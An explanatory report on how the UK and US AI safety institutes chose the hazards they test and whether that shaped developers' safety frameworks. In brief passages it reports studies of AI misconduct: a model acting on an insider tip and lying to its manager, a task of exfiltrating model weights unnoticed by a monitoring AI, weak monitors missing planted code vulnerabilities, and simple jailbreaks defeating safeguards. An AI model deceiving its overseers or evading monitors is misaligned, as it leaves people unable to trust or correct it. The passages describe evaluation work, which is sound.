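# How government AI safety institutes' research priorities shaped the hazards developers evaluate

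## The institutes, the safety frameworks and what influence would mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in November 2023. Both concentrated on a few hazards: help with chemical or biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that act for long stretches with little human oversight. The companies that build the most capable models publish policies on severe risks that cover nearly the same hazards.

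The institutes may have drawn up the list of hazards that companies then adopted, the companies may have chosen those hazards first, or both may have taken the list from somewhere else. The institutes have also had less power than the word "government" suggests. Before asking who influenced whom, it helps to know what these bodies are and what they could have changed.

### Two institutes, five names

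The UK institute began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government created in April 2023 to build a team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute and announced the change in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

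In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled finding only one AI researcher in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when he arrived. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its advisory board included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The institute was therefore close to the intelligence services well before it became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ took over as interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer since 2024, also advises the prime minister on AI.

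The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The department created it in November 2023 to support the tasks that President Biden's executive order on AI had given Commerce a month earlier (Nextgov, *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work*, 2024). Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, and its first chief technology officer was Elham Tabassi (Husch Blackwell, *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would stay inside NIST (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

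The US institute's leadership has been unstable since April 2026, when the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the institute still had no permanent leader and that the head of its parent institute was also serving as acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

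The US institute also has a smaller budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget by the Associated Press's figures. Transformer included a loan in its count, which raised the US total for 2026 to about $15 million, but the UK institute still had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

### What neither institute could require

When they were founded, neither the UK institute nor the US institute could compel a developer to submit a model for testing. The UK institute "is not a regulator and will not make government policy", according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its access depended on a promise to collaborate on safety evaluations, which leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta made at the Bletchley Park summit in November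 2023. The US institute signed separate voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's general guidance on managing AI risk was also voluntary.

Three years on, little of this has changed in law. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that nobody at the leading AI firms or in the federal government had a legal duty to listen to the US institute, and that the UK institute also lacked direct regulatory powers. A month earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and one clause bars reading the order as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National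 Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The head of NIST has only a consultative role, and the order does not mention the institute. Officials finalised the resulting framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On the day of the order, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the US institute, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

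Governments do have power over developers. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the US institute was only peripherally involved in that decision, although its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. Other parts of government held that kind of coercive power, so an institute could influence developers only by being useful or persuasive, or perhaps because developers hoped that cooperating now would mean lighter rules later.

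### Safety frameworks and tracked categories

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe hazards. In it, the developer names the hazards, describes how capable a model must be before each becomes a serious concern, and commits to a response when a model reaches that level. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers can revise their own frameworks.

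Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, lists cyber offence as a hazard in its safety framework. Its threshold is a model that can break into a well-defended office network, from first scan to stolen files, without expert guidance. Before each major release, Larkspur's engineers test the model on twenty mock networks, and if it completes the attack on five or more, they treat the threshold as reached. Larkspur has promised not to release such a model until it has added filters against requests for these attacks and checked that the filters work.

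Cyber offence is then a tracked category for Larkspur, because the framework sets a capability threshold for it and the company has committed to regular evaluation. Now suppose the same document has a page on manipulation, where Larkspur calls the problem serious and promises to fund research. Manipulation is not a tracked category, so no test result would oblige the company to do anything. A comparison between companies and institutes that counts every hazard a framework mentions will therefore overstate the overlap.

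### The hazards in plain words

Chemical and biological misuse means using a model to help make or use chemical or biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute studies this misuse under the heading "dual-use science", because a model that is good at science can help both medical researchers and people who want to poison others. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* leaves out the details of that work.

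Cyber offence is the use of a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It covers both a criminal who asks a model for attack code and a model that breaks into a network by itself.

Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long sequences of actions in ways that may limit human oversight. One worry is that a model might copy itself across the internet. Staff at the AI Security Institute broke this kind of copying down into smaller abilities and built 50 test tasks around them. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behavior) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model noticing.

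Manipulation is harmful influence by a model on what people believe or do. The UK institute calls this area "human influence", and some developers call it "persuasion". Bias is unfair treatment of people because of the group they belong to. It fits poorly with the other hazards because a weak model can be as biased as a strong one, so there is no obvious level of capability at which to set a threshold.

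The UK agenda also covers criminal misuse and societal resilience, which concerns how widespread adoption of AI affects the economy and society. The US list is shorter. The institute's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its focus as "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

### Pre-deployment testing

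In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its public release, under a voluntary agreement with the developer. The developer frequently gives the testers a version with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes, so that they can measure what the model can do and not just what it refuses to do. The testers report their results to the developer, which decides what, if anything, to change before release.

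### Four things an institute might change

Suppose staff at one of the institutes test Larkspur's next model. What might be different afterwards?

The institutes might influence the list of hazards. Larkspur could move manipulation from its statement of intentions to a tracked category, with a threshold and a test. This is probably what most people mean when they say that the institutes shaped the agenda, and it is the hardest claim to prove, because it requires showing that the company would not have done the same anyway. Influence on the list can also be invisible. If Larkspur had been about to drop cyber offence but kept it because government testers took it seriously, its safety framework would look the same as before.

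Larkspur might lower the threshold from a model that can break into a "well-defended office network" to one that can break into a poorly defended hospital's network. The hazard would be the same, but the company would have to act on a weaker model.

The method of testing might change instead, with the list left alone. Say Larkspur's engineers gave the model basic tools and one attempt at each of the twenty networks, and it got through three. The institute's testers give it better tools and ten attempts at each, and it gets through seven. Such a disagreement is realistic. Staff at the AI Security Institute write that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. For this reason they have cyber experts probe models by hand, and a separate strand of their research aims to get the best possible performance out of a model before anyone scores it. If Larkspur adopts the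 testers' method, cyber offence stays on its list and the threshold stays at five, but the model now counts as dangerous and Larkspur owes the response it promised. Influence over testing can therefore have much the same effect as a lower threshold, and somebody who only compared successive versions of the framework would miss it.

The last possibility is a change in what the public gets to read. Developers usually release a system card with a new model, which describes its tests and their results. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both included several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered, and none from the US institute. This is decent evidence that the UK institute's findings are published, but much weaker evidence that the US institute found nothing, because its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026,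 some of them on unreleased models, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. It does still publish other material, and the news list at NIST includes a guide to incident readiness under the CAISSI name. A finding shared privately with a developer may change a great deal without leaving a public record.

Fixing vulnerabilities falls outside all of these. If testers find a vulnerability in Larkspur's filters and its engineers patch it, the model is safer, and this may well be the most valuable result of a testing agreement. But Larkspur still evaluates the same hazards, against the same thresholds, in the same way. A long record of such fixes would show that an institute was useful, but not that it helped choose what developers look for.

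### Timeline

- April 2023: The UK government creates the AI Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 2 November 2023: The UK government launches the AI Safety Institute in its place.
- November 2023: The US Commerce Department creates the US AI Safety Institute within NIST.
- 2024: In April the two governments sign a memorandum on joint work, as the AI Security Institute reported; in the course of the year OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US institute.
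- 14 February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: Lutnick announces that the US institute will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with the US institute.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government access to some models before release.
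- 12 October 2026: Reuters, already using the name CAISSI, relays the plan to move three of the US institute's senior officials to the White House.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that the US institute still has no permanent leader.

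## Three explanations of why the lists match

Most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber attacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a scientific review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. A few frameworks also cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. In 2025, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, models that copy themselves, and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The core of most frameworks still closely resembles the institutes' priorities.

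Developers describe the overlap as an agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, writes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a consensus is emerging on those same hazards. It adds that developers regularly discuss extreme risks with academics, governments and other companies. Because these groups talk so often, the consensus could have started with any of them.

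### The institutes led

The case for the institutes has four premises.

1. An institute can draw on classified information about threats, which developers mostly lack.
2. It can test unreleased models from several companies, while each company sees only its own.
3. It has official standing, and developers want to stay on good terms with governments.
4. A developer that knows what the government will test for has a strong reason to test for the same things first.

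If all of these hold, developers' lists would come to resemble the institutes' lists without anyone issuing an order.

The UK's AI Security Institute itself makes the argument from secret knowledge. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that state-backed testers can use national-security information in their tests. Working out how a model's abilities would lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about who might cause it and how. A company's biologists can read the published papers on a pathogen, but probably not an intelligence file on who has tried to obtain it.

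*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) argues that being part of government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access to companies' models, because companies that refuse may face stronger enforcement later. The UK institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK AI regulation, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but found one that moved as fast as a startup. But access was patchy early on. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, relayed reports in *Safety first?* that three of the four major developers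 had not given the UK institute the early access it had asked for.

Fort (2024) makes the argument from official standing in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, arguing that the institutes are well placed to shape international safety standards because they combine technical expertise, a place in government and the power to bring people together. Fort's claim is about the institutes' potential. The best example of something they did comes from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where, in Ilott and Leung's words, "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies" to identify, assess and manage risks.

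The wording of those commitments gives the institutes limited influence. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds, and to set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in the United States, so the clause gave the UK institute no special role in setting their thresholds. The commitments also let each company choose its own hazards. Ministers did name some in a separate statement at the summit, mentioning help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

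This explanation depends most on its premise about incentives, which has the least evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society, who reported that evaluations may not always lead to meaningful changes in company practice or in decisions about model releases. Since neither government institute could block a release, a developer could let government staff test for a hazard and still leave that hazard out of its own framework.

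The UK institute also claims less influence than this explanation requires. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), lists ten achievements. They include evaluation software that companies now use and dozens of vulnerabilities that staff found while testing safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. He does not say that any developer added a hazard to its list because of the institute. He was describing the institute's successes, so he had good reason to mention this if it had happened, although he may have left it out to protect a company's confidentiality.

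The full claim, that the institutes gave developers their list of hazards, is therefore pieced together from several sources. Araujo and colleagues describe what the institutes do, Fort argues for what they could do, and the UK institute's leaders claim influence over testing, standards and repairs. Reaching the full claim from these sources requires adding the step about incentives.

### Developers and researchers led

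In 2021 the UK government worried mainly about bias, opaque systems and jobs. Its AI strategy that year covered catastrophic risks in a section at the end, which proposed future work on them. In spring 2023 ministers announced the £100 million AI Foundation Model Taskforce to build British capability and encourage wide use of safe and reliable models. By that summer, the taskforce was working mainly on AI safety.

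Ritchie and colleagues describe what happened in between. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The same month they met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed how severe that risk was, and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Sunak announced the summit in June, and his government refocused the taskforce on safety under Ian Hogarth, who had warned against a race to build artificial general intelligence.

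The vocabulary moved in the same direction. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed "frontier AI regulation", meaning rules for the most powerful models, which might have dangerous capabilities relevant to cyber and biological attacks. Developers then called their industry body the Frontier Model Forum, and the government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Anderljung, the proposal's lead author, also co-wrote the history, so this is partly a participant's account, but both new names are public record.

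The tests were also older than the institutes. Araujo and colleagues write that safety evaluation took off inside companies and a few non-profit research groups in late 2022 and early 2023. The institutes then hired from that field. The US institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on making AI systems safer by having them debate each other. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), a critical report on the UK taskforce, says that Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was also part of the taskforce, and that the government was working with his Alignment Research Center on the summit.

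Perhaps the best evidence is the UK AI Safety Institute's early account of its approach to evaluations, which described its agenda as "scoped and prioritised based on engagement across industry and academia". The Seoul commitments also drew on industry work. Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments were inspired by frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. So the best example of government influence over safety frameworks was itself based, at least in part, on what companies had done. Lawmakers have since used the frameworks as a source and point of reference for legislation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve of them.

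Critics also point to industry influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that current evaluations seem designed to meet "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than the interests of the public or regulators. Araujo and colleagues report a similar worry about regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. The worry arises because much of the institutes' work rests on voluntary commitments that began in the private sector.

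These criticisms support the explanation only loosely, because a test can suit a company's interests even if somebody else thought of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that commercial incentives push large companies towards testing performance and the safety problems that threaten their reputation. If those incentives alone shaped the frameworks, one would expect them to focus on offensive answers and biased hiring advice, which damage a company's reputation far more often than nerve agents do. Something besides commercial interest probably led the frameworks to focus on weapons.

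The lists may match because a research community with its own view of what matters shaped both. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a study by Ahmed and colleagues of AI safety as an "epistemic community", roughly a network of experts who share a view of a problem. According to the quoted passage, its members generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". If this community staffed both the companies' safety teams and the institutes, companies may not have persuaded the institutes of anything, because both would have hired people who already agreed about the hazards. This would still count as researchers leading, but not as corporate influence.

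### National-security officials set the list for both

Defence and intelligence agencies worried about chemical weapons, biological weapons and attacks on computer networks long before anyone worried that a chatbot might help with them. Officials who had to say in 2023 what could go badly wrong with AI would probably have started with these threats. This explanation also requires that the officials had a way to reach both the institutes and the developers, and that both had reasons to listen.

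Security agencies were well placed to influence the UK's AI Security Institute, since the director of GCHQ sat on its advisory board. The institute writes in its research agenda that its list of risks may change as it gathers input from governments, society and national security. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. For cyber offence, staff work with security partners to identify harmful scenarios, then define the abilities a model would need for each one and build tests that measure those abilities. A security official who helps choose the scenarios therefore influences which abilities the institute tests.

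However, the agenda uses the institute's new name, so it dates from 2025 or later and is weak evidence about how staff chose hazards in 2023. *Early lessons*, which predates the new name, gives a more mixed answer. It says staff looked for the greatest potential harm, for areas where government had special expertise, such as national security, and for work that others were not already doing.

According to Ritchie and colleagues, President Biden's executive order required US developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. It also introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general model that is good at tasks posing serious security risks, or that someone could easily make good at them. A company that had to report its safety tests would have had reason to look at the hazards the government cared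 about. The order came out as the institutes were starting, so its drafters could hardly have copied a list from them.

This explanation is also a reconstruction, based on the institute's account of its partners and on the order. These sources show that security officials had access to both sides and some influence, but not that the officials gave anyone a list.

Autonomy is the hazard least well explained by the idea that security officials set the list. Intelligence agencies have dealt with poisons and hackers for decades, but they had no established department for software that escapes its operators. The Frontier Model Forum calls threats from advanced autonomous behaviour "novel". AI safety researchers had been concerned about them for longer, so if security officials did set the whole list, they probably took this item from the researchers.

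They may have taken more than that. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a polemic against the AI safety movement, claims that the RAND Corporation heavily shaped Biden's order. RAND is a research organisation with long ties to the US military, and according to the article it had received $25 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. An article this hostile is poor evidence of hidden influence. But if the claim is right, some of what looks like direction by security officials was influence by researchers.

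Secrecy makes this explanation unusually hard to refute. If an official privately briefed a company's safety team and the team changed its list the next week, the public record might show nothing. That is a reason to treat the explanation as tentative, since someone could cite the same lack of evidence for almost any claim of secret influence.

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

The explanations lead to different expectations about events that outsiders can partly observe.

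| | If the institutes led | If developers and researchers led | If national-security officials led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | A hazard appears in an institute's priorities before it appears in safety frameworks | Research papers and safety frameworks name the hazard before an institute does | Security agencies or a presidential order name the hazard, and then institutes and developers both take it up |
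| After a government test | Developers add hazards, lower thresholds or adopt the testers' methods | Developers repair the flaws but keep their own lists and thresholds | Changes concentrate in weapons and cyber offence, where officials have secret information |
| When an institute's remit changes | Developers' lists change in the same direction, after a delay | Developers' lists stay put unless research or products give a reason to change | A new remit matters little by itself, but both lists move if security priorities move |

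The order of events is harder to check than it looks, because a published date shows only when an organisation was ready to go public. An institute may have discussed a hazard with developers for months before naming it in a document, and a developer may have written a framework because it expected government attention. Around the Bletchley summit, for instance, seven leading companies published policies in nine areas of AI safety, according to Araujo and colleagues. The UK institute did not yet exist when the preparations began, but the taskforce that became it did. Even a clear order would not be enough to show influence, since the later party may never have looked at the earlier list.

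In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stresses the repairs that companies make after a government test. These repairs cannot show why the lists match, because a company would want to fix a hole in its safeguards whoever had chosen the hazard.

A change in an institute's remit could be the best test of its influence, because the change may come from politicians and owe little to new evidence about the hazards. If developers' lists then change too, the institute's priorities may be the reason. But the same politicians can also put pressure on companies directly, so a developer that drops a hazard may be responding to the White House rather than the institute. And when both institutes turned towards national security in 2025, weapons and cyber offence were already central to most frameworks,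 so developers didn't need to change how they treated them. Developers could still drop broader hazards such as bias and manipulation, but only if they already tracked them.

### Why a matching list cannot decide between them

If someone initially thinks the three explanations are equally likely, and that each would produce matching lists nine times out of ten, then learning that the lists match should not change their view. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, and here its probability is 0.9 under all three.

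The lists could also match without any influence. The UK institute looked for the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and safety frameworks cover severe hazards by definition. If two groups separately ask how a machine that is good at science, programming and long tasks could harm many people, they will probably produce similar short lists.

Differences between the lists are better evidence of where they came from than similarities are, because two organisations can list the same hazards independently. Most frameworks refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a grouping that military and emergency planners already used. The UK institute's *Early lessons* names only chemical and biological misuse. This suggests that developers took the phrase from security officials, or from people who had read their documents, rather than from the institute. The evidence is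 weak, though, because companies could have picked up the phrase almost anywhere.

Different explanations may also be true of different hazards, or of different parts of the same framework. Suppose the founders of Larkspur, the invented company, learned about autonomy from research papers and put it on their list from the start. They added chemical and biological misuse after a briefing from defence officials. Cyber offence was already on the list, but the engineers rewrote their tests for it after an institute's staff got much further with the same model. Researchers, security officials and the institute would each have shaped the framework, but the finished list would look the same as if any one of them had written it.

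The groups are even harder to separate because people move between them. Christiano worked at OpenAI, set up his own research group, was part of the UK taskforce and then joined the US institute. If he had recommended the same test in each job, his recommendation would have counted as influence by a developer, a researcher or an institute, depending on the year.

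## How the two institutes chose their hazards, 2023 to 2024

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak promised that the UK institute would test new types of AI, "exploring all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The government repeated the promise when it launched the institute on 2 November. By October 2024 the institute had settled on four areas for its tests, and its staff did not mention bias when they described those areas.

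Sunak gave two reasons for doing this work inside government. Only the companies were testing their models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The second reason had more influence on the institute's later work. It applies to only a few hazards, whereas a company could test its own model too leniently for any hazard, from biased hiring advice to nerve agents. Sunak also said that leaders had a duty to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of extreme risks. That fits the account in which developers and researchers brought these risks to ministers.

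### From every risk to four areas

The summit had a narrower scope than the institute. According to the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit would focus on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation also mattered, but were best addressed through existing international processes and each country's own policies. Within about a week, ministers promised that the institute would study bias and held a summit that left bias to others. A summit and an institute can reasonably differ in scope, but the government limited the summit's scope to avoid duplicating existing work, and a year later the institute used the same reason in its own rule for choosing hazards.

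UK officials also prepared a discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said did not represent government policy. Its main risk chapters covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The paper classed bias and disruption to jobs as societal harms, and disinformation campaigns, cyber attacks, and chemical and biological weapons as misuse.

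In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute summarised the paper's areas as misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. Most of this is rewording, but replacing "loss of control" with "autonomous systems" made a practical difference. Loss of control is an outcome that, according to the paper, many experts thought very unlikely. Models are already autonomous to some degree, so testers can measure autonomy without settling how likely loss of control is.

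The institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), still covered a broad range of hazards. It listed four likely areas for early tests: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, system safety and security, and loss of control. Dual-use capabilities included persuasion and large-scale disinformation as well as weapons and cybercrime. Societal impacts included manipulation, biased outputs, privacy harms, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. Officials expected the list to grow as the institute grew.

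The institute's list of hazards shrank within three months. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, dated 5 February 2024, the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), limited work on misuse to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence, dropping persuasion and disinformation from that area. He kept societal impacts, but described them only as the effects people feel from interacting with AI systems and the kinds of tasks they use the systems for.

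| Hazard | Founding document, November 2023 | Approach to evaluations, February 2024 | Published results, May 2024 | Stated priorities, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Yes | Misuse |
| Cyber offence | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Yes | Misuse |
| Autonomy | Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Yes | Autonomous systems |
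| Manipulation | Dual-use capabilities and societal impacts | Persuasion by autonomous systems; psychological effects as a future focus | No | Societal impacts |
| Bias | Societal impacts | A case study | No | Not named |

The institute gave two reasons for its February list: it would begin with risks that were "both significant and plausible", and with areas where it had the staff or could find a partner. Staffing mattered because an institute with two dozen researchers will test what they know how to test. Hogarth treated the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI as the main measure of its progress, and by January the total was 168 years. Much of the available experience was at the leading companies, so hiring for it probably brought in people who already shared those companies' view of the hazards. But the institute also hired for societal impacts, making Chris Summerfield,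 a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, one of its three research directors.

The AI Safety Institute could test for bias, and its staff had already done so. They invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend careers. When the model was told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When it was told that the parents were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74% of the time. The test was well designed, because different career recommendations can lead to different earnings. But in its plans for further work on societal impacts, the institute gave particular weight to psychological effects and changes in people's beliefs.

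For autonomy, the institute relied on outside research groups. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, showed an agent planning a phishing attack on a student volunteer. The agent researched its target and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. Apollo Research built a simulated trading firm in which a model acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger one's code for planted vulnerabilities, and the weaker model missed about half of them.

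The institute presented these as demonstrations for the summit and warned against treating them as robust evaluations. They are still good evidence that its early work on autonomy came from independent safety researchers, who had working examples when the government was only just building a team.

### What the UK institute published in May 2024

AISI (2024) published its first technical results in May, from tests of five language models already in public use. It referred to the models by colour instead of name. The tests covered cyber offence, chemistry and biology, agents, and safeguards.

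Staff tested cyber offence with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text. They used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 that experts had written privately so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school set but struggled with the university set. They did about as well on the private challenges, so they probably had not just memorised solutions.

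For chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 private questions. The institute compared their answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The questions tested knowledge, however, and someone who can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out. The institute planned to test longer scientific tasks next.

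The agent tests used software tasks, which staff sorted by how long a human engineer would need. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that take a person less than an hour. No model completed any of the tasks that take a person more than four hours.

Safeguards did badly against simple attacks, which got every model in that test to comply with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, which suggests that the harmful answers may have been accurate too.

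AISI published no results on societal impacts and wrote only that research on how AI systems affect their users was under way. It was already working with national-security experts elsewhere in government on its next tests in chemistry, biology and cyber offence.

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had reported results for four language models, but its May post describes five. The institute did not explain the difference. The October figure may come from the safeguards results, which cover only four of the models. Five is the right figure for the exercise as a whole.

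### The selection rule

In the same October post, the AI Security Institute said its "general heuristic" for choosing areas was to focus on critical risks with the greatest potential for harm. It also favoured areas where government could add value through special expertise, such as national security, and where it would not duplicate work elsewhere. The post does not make clear whether a hazard had to meet all of these conditions, or how much each one counted.

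Suppose the institute had the money for one more testing team in 2024 and had proposals to test for cyberattack, manipulation, bias or help with bioweapons. The institute never published scores for such a choice, but its own documents and the government's contain most of the relevant arguments.

Help with bioweapons ranks high on potential harm because a successful attack could kill a great many people. In the summit discussion paper, the UK government reported that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger, and that no study had yet properly compared AI with a web search. That doubt matters less when the criterion is potential harm rather than likely harm. Government also has special expertise here because it holds secret information about who might try such an attack and how.

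The condition about duplication is harder to apply to help with bioweapons. DSIT had written in November 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced models were taking place inside the companies that made them. If the institute had counted those tests as work that others were already doing, help with bioweapons might have failed the condition. It evidently did not count them, probably because outsiders could not verify a company's results, so a government test would check the company's work rather than duplicate it.

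Cyberattacks meet the criteria for similar reasons. Attackers already target hospitals, power networks and banks, so the harm is easier to picture than that of an engineered epidemic, though the worst case is probably less deadly. The government has its own cyber defenders and intelligence about hostile groups. Private security firms also have plenty of expertise, and one, Trail of Bits, helped the institute with its early research. But these firms would not normally have a government's secret information or its early access to models.

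Whether government has special expertise in manipulation depends on the kind of manipulation. Foreign disinformation campaigns fall within the work of the intelligence agencies, so government has special expertise in models that assist them. But a psychologist would probably know more than those agencies about a chatbot that gradually makes a lonely user more extreme. The potential harm is also hard to judge, because small changes in the beliefs of millions of people could do great damage to a country, but there might be no single event that anyone could point to. Manipulation is therefore a borderline case, and the institute treated it as one. It removed disinformation from its work on misuse but kept testing, under societal impacts, how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs.

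Bias fits the criteria least well. According to the discussion paper, biased decisions in recruitment, lending and healthcare could have profound consequences. Bias might therefore meet the "greatest potential for harm" criterion if that means the total harm across everyone affected, but not if it means the worst single event, because the harm is spread over a very large number of separate decisions. Testing for bias also doesn't require secret information, and others were clearly working on it. For societal impacts in general, DSIT had itself named the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing Institute and the government's own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as organisations whose work it could build on.

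The rule was harder on bias than on bioweapons. Work by universities and charities counted against having a bias team, but the companies' own work did not count against having a bioweapons team. This is defensible, because companies, unlike universities, have an interest in their models passing the tests. However, universities could rarely test a model before its release, as the institute could, so a pre-release test for bias would have duplicated very little.

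Autonomy does not fit the rule well. The potential harm is large if one takes loss of control seriously, but it is less clear that government had special expertise in language models that act by themselves. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that agents were an area where technical experts in the heart of government "might provide huge value". This is a reason to acquire expertise, but the written rule favours areas where government already has it. The institute more likely listed autonomy because the researchers it hired and worked with were worried about it.

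The institute published its rule eight months after the list, so staff may have written it to justify choices they had already made. Two of its conditions are older, though. Sunak had argued in October 2023 that only governments could assess risks to national security, and the summit's organisers had left bias to others to avoid duplicating their work. The ideas behind the rule therefore came largely from ministers and officials, before the institute existed.

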